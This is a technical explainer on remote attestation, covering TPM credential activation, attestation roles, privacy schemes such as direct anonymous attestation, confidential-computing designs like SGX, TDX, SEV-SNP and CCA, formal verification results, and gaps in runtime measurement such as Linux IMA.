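The defence begins with the *endorsement key*, which is unique to each TPM. The TPM's maker signs a certificate for this key, and the verifier checks the certificate against root certificates it already holds for the makers it accepts. The endorsement key usually cannot sign quotes, because its settings allow it only to decrypt. The TPM therefore creates a separate attestation key to sign them, and the verifier needs proof that both keys are in the same chip.

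*Credential activation* provides that proof. Google's *Credential Activation* calls it a poorly documented TPM concept and explains it in terms of an encrypted challenge. The server doing the enrolment first calculates the *name* of the attestation key, a digest of its public half and its properties:

N = H(public half of the attestation key, its properties)

The properties include whether the key can leave the chip and what the chip may use it for. The server then chooses a random secret *s* and encrypts it together with the name, using the public half of the endorsement key:

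C = Enc_EK(N, s)

The full procedure is:

1. The machine sends the endorsement key's certificate, the public half of the attestation key and the attestation key's properties.
2. The server checks the certificate. It also checks that the properties describe a key that cannot leave the TPM and that signs only attestation structures. It then sends C.
3. The TPM decrypts C with the private half of the endorsement key. It calculates the name of the attestation key it has loaded and releases *s* only if that name equals N.
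4. The machine returns *s*, and the server accepts the attestation key.

An attacker without a genuine TPM cannot decrypt C. An attacker who has one, but wants to enrol a key made in software, has to describe that key's properties. If they say the key can be copied, the server rejects it. If they say it is fixed to the chip, the name N includes that false description. The TPM holds no key with that name, because it does not allow a software key to be imported with that property set, so it does not release *s*.

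The machine does not have to return *s* in a separate message. According to a tutorial hosted by broken-by-design.fr, the server can wait until the machine uses the secret, which reduces enrolment and attestation to a single round trip. For example, the secret might be the key that decrypts the files the machine has requested, so a machine that fails the test cannot read them.

Makers of network equipment can avoid credential activation. In Fedorkow and colleagues' scheme, a router leaves the factory with an attestation key and a certificate for it, signed by the manufacturer and carrying the router's serial number. A second key, whose certificate carries the same serial number, authenticates the router's connection to the verifier. If a compromised router passed the challenge to a healthy one and returned the healthy router's quote, the serial numbers would differ and the verifier could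 detect the fraud. Credential activation alone does not protect against this, because it shows that two keys share a TPM but not which machine contains it. An owner who does not want to rely on the manufacturer's keys can install local ones, for example after inspecting the router in a secure room, and Fedorkow and colleagues tell owners to pair these keys as the manufacturer does.

### The parties a verifier has to believe

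The employer began with a machine whose reports about itself it could not accept. After the exchange, it relies on several other parties. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) provides a common vocabulary for these parties and defines the roles in this table. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published it as an informational document, RFC 9334. The examples and failures in the table follow from the document's definitions.

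| Role | In the laptop example | What its error or dishonesty allows |
|---|---|---|
| Endorser | The TPM's maker, and the laptop's maker for the first start-up code | If it certifies a key held outside a TPM, the holder can sign any quote |
| Reference value provider | The publishers of the firmware and operating system | A malicious program's digest appears on the list of good ones |
| Verifier | The employer's checking server, or a cloud service | It approves machines without checking them |
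| Verifier owner | The administrator who sets the rules for judging evidence | The rules ignore a register that matters |
| Relying party owner | The administrator who sets the rules for admission | The network admits machines that failed |

The table omits the attester because the verifier is meant to trust it as little as possible, though some trust is unavoidable. Birkholz and colleagues observe that some components, usually called roots of trust, produce no evidence about themselves, so an endorser has to vouch for them. The laptop's first start-up code and its TPM are two such components.

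Trust in the endorser's certificate depends on how the factory handled the TPM's key. If the maker generates the key on another computer and copies it into the TPM, that computer and the path to the chip both need protection. Encrypting the key on the way requires another key, which somebody must also have installed safely. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is recursive and say makers usually end it with a mixture of cryptography and physical security, which can be as simple as locked doors and limited access. Generating the key inside the chip removes the need to keep it secret in transit, but the factory must still make sure that nobody substitutes another public key before the maker signs the certificate.

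A relying party that doubts the verifier can ask it to attest first, but must then trust some other means of judging the verifier's evidence. One organisation may also hold several roles. A router's manufacturer is often both its endorser and the provider of its reference values, in which case two rows of the table depend on the same company's honesty. An owner can reduce this dependence by loading the keys of its own machines directly into the verifier, which then rejects any other machines from the same factory.

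The verifier and the relying party can be the same server. If they are separate, the evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the *passport model*, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the *background-check model*, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model exposes the evidence to fewer parties, but the attester may present an outdated result, so the result needs an expiry time or some other proof of freshness.

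Nonces are awkward here because each party that wants fresh evidence has to issue one and remember it. Signed timestamps avoid this but need a clock that the attester's owner, or malware, cannot set back. A central service can instead regularly send everyone a new identifier for the current period, which attesters include in their evidence. But an attacker who can delay these identifiers on their way to a verifier can get the verifier to accept evidence from before a machine was compromised.

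### Evidence that carries its own checking code

The verifier's software is also part of the trusted computing base, and it grows with every kind of machine it supports, because each chip maker has its own evidence format and the verifier needs a parser for each one. Parsers are a common source of security flaws, and these ones read data that an attacker may have written. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source verifier Trustee contains 11 such modules, which run inside the verifier's own process. A flaw in one of them could let an attacker falsify the results for all the others.

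Sadri Sinaki and colleagues propose that the attester supply or name the code for checking its evidence. The verifier runs this code in a *sandbox*, a confined environment in which the code cannot read the verifier's signing key or interfere with other checks. The code parses the evidence, checks the signatures and returns a list of findings. The verifier then compares the findings with its policy and signs the result.

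An attacker who can supply the checking code could supply code that approves everything, so the verifier measures that code too. It hashes the code before running it and includes the hash in the signed result, along with the public key of whoever signed the code. The verifier's policy lists the hashes or signers that it accepts for each kind of machine. The verifier must choose the policy without using the code's findings. Otherwise, malicious code could report that it had examined an Intel machine and so select the rules for Intel machines. Code from unknown signers may still run, with limited computation and no network access, but the verifier disregards its findings unless the policy permits them.

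The team tested the design on evidence from AMD and Intel processors and on two kinds of software evidence that Trustee could not handle. For AMD evidence, the extra delay was under 3 milliseconds when the host computer accelerated the cryptography. The sandbox limits the harm that a flaw in one platform's checking code can do to other platforms, but it cannot detect approved code that checks its own platform's evidence incorrectly. Under this scheme, the chip maker, which already vouches for the chip, usually vouches for the checking code too. If it publishes and signs a checker that overlooks an invalid certificate, the verifier will accept the bad evidence.

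### One key would make every machine traceable

A verifier, or anyone else who sees the key that signs a machine's quotes, can use that key to recognise the machine. tpm2-software gives the example of a smart lock that uses separate companies for face recognition, two-factor login and logging. If the lock signs with the same key for all three, those companies or an analytics firm could combine their records and work out that its owner unlocks the door by face at certain hours. Personal computers and phones raise the same privacy concern, but a router's serial number doesn't need to be hidden from the network's administrator, so Fedorkow and colleagues can include it in the certificate.

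One way to keep the verifier from identifying individual machines is to give them all the same private key. But if one copy leaks, the verifier can no longer trust any of the machines, and the maker has to install a new key in every one.

A second answer is a *privacy authority*, also called a privacy certification authority. The TPM creates a new attestation key for each service, or even for each quote. The authority checks the endorsement key's certificate, runs credential activation and then vouches for the new key without revealing which TPM it belongs to. In the tutorial's version, the service gives the authority a one-time token, which the authority passes to the machine only if the checks succeed. The machine then shows the token to the service as proof that some registered TPM holds the key. Google uses this arrangement in ChromeOS, its Chromebook operating system, where a background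 program described in Google's *Attestation* communicates with a privacy authority for the machine.

The authority knows which endorsement key corresponds to each attestation key. If it shares its records with a service, or someone steals them, the machines become traceable again. It also has to be available whenever a machine needs a new key. But it can easily exclude a compromised TPM if it stops vouching for that TPM's keys.

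*Direct anonymous attestation*, published by Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen in 2004, removes the party that knows who signed. It builds on the *group signature*, in which every member of a group has a different private key but a single public key checks all their signatures. A verifier learns that some member signed, but not which one. In an ordinary group signature scheme, a manager can identify the signer if necessary, but Brickell and his co-authors left that power out.

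Each TPM chooses a secret number *f*. An *issuer*, which may be the TPM's maker, checks the endorsement key once and signs *f* without seeing it. The TPM keeps this signature as its credential. To attest, it produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the verifier that the TPM holds a valid credential and reveals nothing else about it. The issuer could not link the proof to the credential, even if it pooled its records with the verifier.

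Along with the proof, the TPM sends a pseudonym calculated from *f* and a number *B*, called the base:

K = B^f mod p

Here *p* is a prime number, and the proof shows that the pseudonym and the credential contain the same *f*. With the toy values *p* = 23 and *f* = 7, a base of 2 gives K = 13, and a base of 3 gives K = 2. With realistically large numbers, nobody can feasibly compute *f* from K, or tell that two pseudonyms with different bases came from the same TPM.

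The base determines which signatures a verifier can link. If the TPM uses a new random base each time, no verifier can link any two of its signatures. If a bank always requires base 2, it sees 13 at every visit and recognises a returning customer without knowing which chip they have. A shop that requires base 3 sees only 2, so the bank and the shop cannot match their records.

The pseudonym also lets verifiers reject signatures made with a leaked key. Suppose someone extracts the number 7 from a TPM and publishes it, so that anyone can pose as a genuine TPM. Verifiers add 7 to a list. For each new signature, they raise the base to every number on the list and reject the signature if any result equals K. With base 2, a signature made with the leaked 7 has K = 13, which matches, while a TPM whose secret is 4 sends K = 16 and passes. Nobody has to identify the chip that leaked or replace the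 keys of the others.

This works only once the verifiers know the leaked number. A thief who keeps it private can sell false attestations, and if the bases are random, nobody can see that they all come from one key. With a fixed base, verifiers can detect the thief sooner because one pseudonym would appear far too often. Intel's variant, Enhanced Privacy ID, can also exclude a key known only from a signature it made. Other TPMs then have to prove they did not make that signature.

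Both methods hide only the key, so a machine that keeps the same network address or host name is still easy to track. The event log can also identify it, since very few computers may share an unusual combination of drivers and versions, and an attacker could use the same list to find software with known flaws. The verifier wants comprehensive information, but the owner has good reasons to limit what it discloses. *Property-based Remote Attestation* (Bechtold, 2005) describes a proposal by Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble to reduce this conflict, in which the machine would prove that it has a required property, such as keeping its users' files separate, without revealing its detailed configuration. Someone would still have to decide which configurations have the property, and the verifier would have to trust that decision.

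### When the owner is the adversary

The same protocol works equally well against thieves, malware and the person who bought the machine. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract or modify its attestation keys, because the owner could then forge evidence. They give the user of a mobile phone as an example. One of their use cases is a manufacturer that wants to keep a machine-learning model secret from attackers, who may include its own customers.

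Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called this "treacherous computing" in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, because the computer would obey the companies that supplied its software and could refuse to obey its owner. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, added an economic argument in his *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003). A software company could make documents open only on machines that attest to running its own word processor. Competitors could not read the files, and customers who wanted to switch would have to abandon or convert years of work. Rival programs have traditionally been able to pass as the dominant one by sending a false report, which attestation prevents.

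Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called *owner override* in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). An owner physically present at the computer could have the TPM sign a quote containing PCR values of the owner's choice. Malware could not do this, so attestation would still reveal any change made without the owner's knowledge. An employer, as the owner of its staff's laptops, would keep the override to itself. But a website could no longer force visitors to use a particular browser, because they could have their machines attest to that browser while running another.

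Defenders of trusted computing replied that an override would make the evidence worthless, because a verifier could not tell an accurate quote from one the owner had chosen. This argument is clearly right for a film distributor or a game company, whose adversary is the owner. It is much weaker for the employer, which holds the override, or for a bank that wants to protect honest customers from malware, although a fraudster could talk a customer into using the override. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether anyone should be able to obtain reliable evidence against an owner's wishes. The TPM standard did not adopt the override. Owners can switch the TPM off so that it gives no quote, but they can't make it give a false one, and a service can refuse machines that don't provide a quote.

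For years this dispute had little practical effect on PCs. In 2015 Stallman added a note to his essay saying that TPMs had failed to enforce copy restrictions and were not dangerous. In 2022 he wrote instead that the threat had become real with TPM 2.0.

Games have since brought the question to ordinary PC owners. Cheating programs often run with the same privileges as the operating system, or start before it, so anti-cheat software on the same machine has trouble finding them. Riot Games began requiring a TPM 2.0 and secure boot for *Valorant* on Windows 11 in 2021. In 2025 *Battlefield 6* required secure boot, and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* required secure boot and a TPM 2.0. Activision, which publishes *Call of Duty*, checks the settings remotely through a Microsoft cloud service, so Microsoft is the verifier and Activision is the relying party. Honest players benefit because cheats become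 harder to hide. But neither 2025 game supports Linux, so owners who prefer it have to keep Windows to play.

On Android phones, banking and other apps can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a device is genuine. Since May 2025, its strongest verdict on recent versions of Android has required evidence from the phone's hardware and a security update from the past year. Google must also have certified the operating system. GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android designed for security, does not qualify, although it supports verified boot and the phone's hardware can attest to it accurately. An app's developer can accept GrapheneOS by checking the hardware evidence directly, but then has to maintain its own list of acceptable systems instead of relying on the judgment of Google, which has its own operating system to promote.

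## How do enclaves and confidential virtual machines prove what they are?

A company that rents a virtual machine in a data centre may also want evidence it can rely on without trusting the cloud provider, which owns the hardware. A TPM quote does not help much. It covers the host's firmware, operating system and *hypervisor*, the program that runs many customers' virtual machines on one computer. The customer would need reference values for all of this software, and even if every digest matched, the hypervisor could still read the customer's memory.

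Some processors can instead isolate a single program or virtual machine from the rest of the computer and measure it separately. An *enclave* is a region of memory that the processor stops all other software from accessing, including the operating system. A *confidential virtual machine* is a virtual machine that the processor isolates from its host. The host's operating system and hypervisor still decide when the isolated code runs, and they carry its network traffic. But they are no longer part of the trusted computing base, because the processor stops them from reading the isolated memory or changing it undetected.

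Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, list what a customer using AMD's design must still trust: AMD's factories, keys and firmware, the ciphers, and the customer's own code. The customer must also trust whoever houses the running machine not to attack it physically, for example by tapping the memory bus. This is usually the company that operates the hypervisor, so the customer has to trust the staff who can open the server, even without trusting the company's software. The hypervisor can also stop the virtual machine at any time, which the design is not meant to prevent.

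### Four designs compared

The main designs are Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA).

| Design | Isolated unit | What the measurement covers | What signs the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | An enclave inside an application | The enclave's initial code and data | A special enclave written by Intel |
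| TDX | A virtual machine, called a trust domain | Its initial contents, plus later additions in registers that software can only extend | Another special enclave written by Intel |
| SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Its initial memory and processor state | A small security processor on the same chip |
| CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | Its initial contents and later additions, plus the platform's firmware | Firmware for the realm, and a separate security component for the platform |

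SGX leaves the least code to trust, but developers have to split their program into one part that runs inside the enclave and another outside it, as Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026) note in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*. The other designs can run a complete operating system, which then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

CCA produces two signed statements. According to *SoK Attestation in Confidential Computing*, the realm management monitor, the firmware that isolates realms from one another, signs the realm's measurements with a realm attestation key. The platform's security component uses a different key to sign a statement that covers the platform's firmware and the realm attestation key. If the platform statement didn't cover that key, an attacker could pair a realm's statement from a compromised server with a platform statement from a healthy one.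 The IETF's *CCA Reference Attestation Token* (2026), a draft standard, defines the format of the evidence.

AMD's launch measurement works much like extending a PCR. The security processor loads the virtual machine's initial memory one page at a time (a page is 4 kilobytes) and updates a *launch digest* at each step:

D_new = H(D_old, H(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

H is the hash function SHA-384. Because the address is part of the input, moving the same code to a different place in memory changes the digest. In a typical launch, the digest covers the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel, the kernel's command line and start-up files, and the initial processor state. It does not cover programs that the virtual machine later reads from its disk or downloads. One page holds fresh secret keys, so the security processor measures only that page's address. Including the keys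 would change the digest at every launch, and no verifier could calculate it in advance.

Once the virtual machine is running, it can request an *attestation report*, AMD's equivalent of a quote. The report contains the launch digest, the firmware versions, an identifier for the chip and settings such as whether the host may debug the virtual machine. It also has 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with any data. A verifier's nonce can go there, but the nonce alone doesn't show where the connection ends. The hypervisor carries all the network traffic, so it could forward the report and answer the customer itself. The virtual machine therefore generates a key pair for the encrypted connection, hashes the public key together with the nonce and puts the result in the 64 bytes. A customer who checks this value knows that the connection ends inside the measured virtual machine.

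By default, a modified virtual machine can start, and the customer finds out only when its report arrives. AMD also offers a stricter option, similar to secure boot, in which the customer signs the expected launch digest beforehand and gives it to the host. The security processor refuses to complete the launch if the digest does not match. The virtual machine's reports then include a hash of the customer's signing key, so a verifier can accept any image the customer has signed without keeping a list of digests.

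### From Intel's certificate to a quote

When an application's enclave asks for evidence, an SGX processor produces a *report* with the enclave's measurement and protects it with a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that requires a secret key both to create and to check. Only another enclave on the same machine can obtain that key, and the processor does not directly sign anything that an outside party can check.

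Intel (2025), in the documentation for its quote library, describes how two special enclaves turn this local report into a quote:

1. The *quoting enclave* generates an attestation key. It asks the processor for a report about itself and includes a hash of the key's public half.
2. The *provisioning certification enclave* checks that report and signs it with the *provisioning certification key*, which it derives from secrets in the processor's fuses.
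3. When an application's enclave needs a quote, the quoting enclave checks the application's report and signs it with the attestation key.

Intel publishes a certificate for the provisioning certification key. The verifier follows the chain from Intel's root certificate to the provisioning certification key, then to the attestation key, and then to the quote. The verifier needs to do the first two steps only once for a given attestation key.

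The provisioning certification key is specific to the processor or server and to the security version numbers of its components. A server's owner has to register the server with Intel before anyone can attest to it remotely. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that the server's firmware prepares a file containing keys that its processors share, encrypted for Intel's registration service. Intel uses these keys to generate the certificate, so verifiers rely on Intel to keep the keys secret and to issue certificates honestly. The owner must register the server again after adding or replacing a processor.

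TDX reuses most of this chain. The trust domain gets its report through the TDX module, Intel firmware that isolates trust domains from the hypervisor. A TDX quoting enclave then checks that the report comes from the same machine and signs it. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), the quote contains measurements of both the TDX components and the software in the trust domain. The quoting enclave is an SGX enclave, so a server needs SGX for TDX attestation even if no customer uses SGX. An attacker who extracted the attestation key through a flaw in SGX could therefore forge quotes for trust domains too.

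Weerasena and colleagues describe the TDX attestation key as a global key that Intel manages and say that attestation requires contacting Intel's service. This conflicts with Intel's documentation. The quoting enclave on each machine generates the key, and anyone can verify a quote with stored data. The verifier does need recent lists of acceptable versions and revoked certificates. Intel supplies these lists, which currently expire after 30 days.

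### From AMD's root key to a report

AMD's chain is shorter because its security processor signs reports itself. The *AMD root key* certifies an *AMD signing key* for each processor family. The signing key certifies the *versioned chip endorsement key* (VCEK), which is unique to one chip running one set of firmware versions. The security processor signs the report with the VCEK.

A verifier reads the chip's identifier and the firmware version from the report and downloads the matching certificates from AMD. Asad and colleagues stress that the verifier should not download AMD's root key each time, because an attacker who controls the network could substitute a false one. The verifier then checks for revoked certificates, verifies the signature on the report, and compares the launch digest and settings with its policy.

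The VCEK identifies a chip, so customers could use it to recognise individual servers, which some cloud providers dislike. AMD therefore lets a provider load a different key that AMD certifies for that provider. Reports signed with this key still prove that the processor is genuine, but the key's certificate does not identify the chip.

### A hash chain for firmware versions

Earlier versions of SEV signed attestation reports with a key that stayed the same when the firmware changed. An attacker who controlled the host could install old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to extract the key, and forge reports with any firmware version. Publishing a fix did not help, because the fixed firmware used the same key.

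The VCEK depends on the version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how AMD's Milan processors, the first with SEV-SNP, derive it from a secret *root seed* in the chip. Each component has a *security version number* from 0 to 255, which AMD raises when it fixes a security flaw. The chip assigns the root seed to version 255 and hashes it once for every step down:

S₂₅₅ = root seed

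Sᵥ₋₁ = H(Sᵥ)

The value for version *v* is therefore 255 − *v* hashes from the seed, which puts version 20 at 235 hashes and version 10 at 245. Someone with the value for version 20 can hash it ten more times to get the value for version 10, but going from version 10 to version 20 would require undoing ten hashes, which is infeasible.

Suppose version 10 of the firmware has a flaw and AMD fixes it in version 20. An attacker can reinstall version 10, take it over and extract its secrets. Those secrets only let the attacker forge reports for version 10 or older, so a customer who requires version 20 will reject the forgeries.

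AMD deliberately made it possible to calculate older values from newer ones. New certificates can take time to become available after an update, and until then the server can run the new firmware while signing with a key for the old version. The report gives both the running version and the version behind the signing key. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to set a minimum for the version behind the key, because that is the version the signature proves.

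On Milan, the calculation begins in the security processor's boot ROM, which computes the chain down to the version of the bootloader it is about to run. If this is version 20, the ROM locks the root seed and erases S₂₁ and everything above it. It then hashes S₂₀ with a fixed prefix to produce the bootloader's seed. The prefix keeps this seed from being mistaken for a value in the version chain. The ROM also passes on S₁₉, from which the bootloader can calculate the older values, reaching S₁₀ after nine hashes. The bootloader's seed starts a second chain for the SEV firmware version, and the result of that chain starts a third for the microcode version. The final signing key therefore depends on all three version numbers.

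The scheme protects newer versions only while the root seed stays secret, but Shen and Qin extracted it from Milan processors, as described in a later section.

### DICE: a secret for each layer

Shen and Qin compare AMD's handling of the root seed to the *Device Identifier Composition Engine* (DICE), a Trusted Computing Group design for devices that may be too small or cheap for a TPM. A DICE chip needs a unique secret, a way to hash code, and a lock that makes the secret unreadable until the next reset. At start-up, each layer derives a secret for the next layer from its own secret and the hash of the next layer's code:

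secretₙ₊₁ = KDF(secretₙ, H(codeₙ₊₁))

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way function that makes new keys from existing ones. Each layer must erase or lock its own secret before it hands over control.

The toy hash used earlier for PCRs also works here: h(old, new) = (10·old + 7·new + 3) mod 97. Let the chip's secret be 50, the bootloader's measurement 12 and the operating system's measurement 45. The bootloader receives h(50, 12) = 587 mod 97 = 5, then gives the operating system h(5, 45) = 368 mod 97 = 77. If an attacker alters the bootloader so that its measurement becomes 14, it receives 19 instead of 5, and the unmodified operating system receives 23 instead of 77. The altered bootloader cannot calculate 77 because it never receives the 5, and the chip has already blocked access to the 50.

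For attestation, each layer also generates a key pair from the next layer's secret and signs a certificate containing the new public key and the hash of the next layer's code. The manufacturer certifies the first key in the factory. A verifier can then follow the certificates from the manufacturer to the running software and read each layer's hash. A compromised layer can issue false certificates for the layers above it, but it cannot change its own hash, because the layer below has already signed it.

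AMD's key depends on a version number, so new firmware can still calculate the keys of older versions. A DICE secret instead depends on the code itself, so any change to the code produces an unrelated secret. DICE therefore gives the verifier more precise information, but a device that encrypted its data with the old secret needs another way to recover that data after an update.

### Virtual TPMs and who vouches for them

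SEV-SNP's launch digest covers only the first software loaded into the virtual machine, and SEV-SNP has no extendable registers to record what loads afterwards. Operating systems that already rely on a TPM for this can use a *virtual TPM*, a program that accepts the same commands as a TPM and keeps a separate set of PCRs and keys for one virtual machine.

A virtual TPM is a program, so its endorsement key doesn't come from a chip factory and someone else has to vouch for the key. In an ordinary cloud, the host runs the virtual TPM and the cloud provider vouches for the key. A malicious host could then change the PCRs or sign false quotes. A customer who relied on such a TPM would be trusting the host again, even if the processor protected the virtual machine's memory.

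SEV-SNP can keep the virtual TPM inside the virtual machine but isolated from the operating system. Asad and colleagues describe four privilege levels that the processor enforces within a confidential virtual machine. A small program called the *secure VM service module* runs at level 0, the most privileged, and contains the virtual TPM. The operating system runs at level 2 and cannot read the module's memory, even if an attacker controls the kernel.

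The module requests an attestation report from AMD's security processor and includes a hash of a list of its services. That list can contain the virtual TPM's endorsement key. The report records that the request came from level 0. The operating system cannot obtain such a report because the module erases the key for level 0 requests when it starts. A verifier checks AMD's signature, then the launch digest, which covers the service module, and then the virtual TPM's key. It can then accept the virtual TPM's quotes in the usual way.

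So AMD vouches for the chip, and whoever publishes the service module vouches for the virtual TPM. If the cloud provider supplies the module and its reference value, the customer still depends on the provider's software, although the module is much smaller than a hypervisor. The customer can avoid this by reading the module's source code and building it independently, but only if the build matches the published program byte for byte.

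### Adding a graphics processor

A confidential virtual machine's report covers the software on the main processor. If the virtual machine sends its data to a graphics processing unit (GPU), the customer also needs to know that the GPU is genuine and runs acceptable firmware. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can sign their own reports with a key that NVIDIA certifies.

A verifier can join the two reports in this way:

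1. The GPU's driver, running inside the virtual machine, sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU and checks the GPU's certificate.
2. The virtual machine passes the verifier's nonce to the GPU, which signs a report containing its firmware measurements and the nonce.
3. The virtual machine hashes the GPU's report and puts the hash in the free field of its own report.
4. The verifier checks one report against Intel's or AMD's certificates and the other against NVIDIA's, and confirms that the hash matches.

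The same nonce in both reports would show only that two genuine devices had answered recently, not that the virtual machine sends its data to that particular GPU. The verifier relies on the driver and the checking code for that, so the virtual machine's measurements have to cover both.

Without further hardware support, the GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver has to encrypt data and copy it through memory shared with the host. A newer AMD feature, Trusted I/O, lets a device read and write private memory directly once the virtual machine has accepted the device's attestation. AMD's report shows whether this feature is on.

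According to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the Intel Trust Authority service can verify a trust domain and an NVIDIA GPU together. Customers who use it do not have to rely on the cloud provider's own verifier, but Intel then both endorses the processor and evaluates the evidence.

### What formal verification has covered

These designs involve many keys, messages and special programs, so researchers have used *formal verification* to look for combinations of these that break the design and that a human reviewer might miss. They write a mathematical model of the design and state the properties it should have. Software either proves that a property holds in every possible run of the model or finds a run that violates it. Models of attestation usually assume an attacker who can read, block, alter and invent messages but cannot break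 the cryptography.

Sardar, Fossati and colleagues modelled attestation in CCA and TDX in *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms in Arm CCA*. Earlier work on TDX had examined only the exchange between verifier and attester. Their model also covers the initialisation phase, in which the quoting enclave creates its key and has it certified, and this addition revealed problems. Sardar (2024) reported that if only the components Intel listed as trusted were honest, an attacker could violate all four properties tested: the integrity of the evidence, its freshness, the secrecy of the keys and the authentication of the attester. With a corrected list, the first three held, but authentication still failed, so a verifier could be mistaken about which machine had answered. Sardar informed Intel, which updated its white paper.

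The error was in Intel's account of what a customer must trust, and customers use such accounts to decide whether a design suits them. Sardar also complained that Intel's specifications were incomplete, vague and out of date in places, so a sound proof based on them could still describe a different system from the one Intel ships.

*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) models the commands that hosts and virtual machines can send to AMD's security processor. It checks 42 security properties with a tool called Tamarin and proves all but five. The proofs hold for any number of servers, virtual machines and sessions.

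The five failures all involve virtual machines that the host may move to another server while they are running. In one, a virtual machine on server A requests a report. The host suspends it before A's security processor handles the request, moves it to server B and delivers the request there. B then issues a report with its own identifier and firmware version, and the customer wrongly concludes that the virtual machine was on B when it requested the report. The host could also mislead the customer without redirecting a request. It could run the virtual machine on a server with flawed firmware, move it to an up-to-date server whenever a report is due, and then move it back.

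Customers can forbid such moves, and the corresponding properties then hold. For those who want to allow them, Paradžik and colleagues suggest that the program managing the moves should not transfer a virtual machine between servers with different firmware versions. AMD's specification required the program to enforce a migration policy but did not define one. The team did not try the attacks on real hardware because the open-source tools did not yet fully support moving these virtual machines.

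Their model also leaves out memory encryption and firmware updates, so the proofs do not test the version hash chain in operation. Weerasena and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, cover other parts of SEV. They proved 14 confidentiality and 7 integrity properties, including that one virtual machine cannot decrypt another's memory. As expected, the model failed a test of whether a virtual machine always eventually makes progress, because the hypervisor can stop running it. They assumed that the cloud provider had set up the platform and its keys correctly. In its analysis of CCA, *SoK Attestation in Confidential Computing* similarly assumes that the verifier already has the right public key for the platform. The proof does not cover how the verifier got that key or whether the factory protected the matching private key.

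Before SEV-SNP, only a virtual machine's owner could attest it, and only at launch. *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (Antonino, Derek and Woloszyn, 2023) presents a protocol in which an SGX enclave acts as the owner, so that other parties can check the virtual machine later. The paper proves the protocol secure in Tamarin, using a model that includes both Intel's and AMD's certification services. A customer who used the protocol would have to trust both companies.

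None of these proofs covers the code that runs on the chip. Google's review of TDX's code and design confirmed 10 security flaws, according to Weerasena and colleagues. Even a proof that covers an implementation may be wrong. The designers of VRASED, a small attestation system, verified both its hardware and its software, but other researchers later found several errors in the verification, as *Cerisier* (2026) notes. *Cerisier* also points out that existing proofs about commercial designs do not cover a complete application (an enclave and the client that relies on it) running alongside arbitrary hostile code. It develops a method for proving such results for a *capability machine*, an experimental type of processor that checks a program's permission for every memory access, rather than for the processors that cloud customers rent.

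## What does a matching measurement say about how software will behave?

Suppose a hospital keeps patient records on a server. The server's measurements, which cover the operating system and the records program, all match their reference values. But the records program has a bug that nobody has noticed. If a request contains a patient name too long for the space reserved for it, the extra characters overwrite another part of the program's memory, and a carefully written name can make the program run the sender's instructions.

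The hospital wants the match to show that the server loaded particular bytes, that those bytes came from the source code its auditors read, and that the program will show records only to authorised staff. The quote supports only the first conclusion, and it correctly identifies the flawed program. The relying party wants to know how a program will behave, but it learns only which program was loaded and has to take the vendor's word for its behaviour. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) calls this the most critical shortcoming of remote attestation.

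Knowing the exact program is still useful because, if experts have tested a copy of the same bytes, their findings apply to the hospital's server too. But the match adds nothing to what people already knew about the program. The same is true of a hash of an AI model, which is discussed in a later section.

### After the program has loaded

Three weeks after the server starts, an attacker sends the overlong name. The injected instructions exist only in memory. The program's file on disk and the PCRs have not changed, so the TPM keeps signing the same values. Restarting the server would remove the attacker's instructions but not the bug, so the attacker could send the name again.

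Enclaves have the same gap, because an enclave's measurement covers only its initial contents and not the program that calls it. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRA-TLS* that a malicious program can call a genuine enclave with false inputs, or call its functions in the wrong order, and attestation will still succeed. Their protocol adds a TPM quote and a hash of the calling program, taken when it calls the enclave. The protocol assumes that nobody has tampered with the running kernel, so it returns the kernel to the trusted computing base, from which SGX was meant to exclude it.

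Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), proposed in 2004, keeps measuring files into PCR 10 after start-up. If the hospital's attacker downloads a password-stealing tool and runs it, IMA records the tool's hash before the tool starts. But if the attacker works entirely inside the records program's memory, IMA has no new file to measure.

IMA also skips files that it has already measured. Suppose the hospital installs a corrected records program on a machine that runs for months, and an attacker later puts the flawed version back under the same file name. Wang (2025), a researcher at the University of Illinois, tested this case and told Linux developers that running the old version again added nothing to the log, because the log already had an entry for it from before the update. A file moved to another directory on the same file system also gets no new entry. Mimi Zohar, who helps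 maintain IMA, replied that developers had discussed measuring files again after a set time but that nobody had submitted the code.

Scripts cause another problem. IMA measures a script that a user runs directly. But Wang found that if the user passes the script to an interpreter, the program that carries out its commands, IMA measures only the interpreter. Measuring every file that an interpreter reads would include a lot of ordinary data, and Wang expected the overhead to be unbearable. Linux 6.14 introduced a way for interpreters to check with the kernel whether a file may run as code, but each interpreter has to use it.

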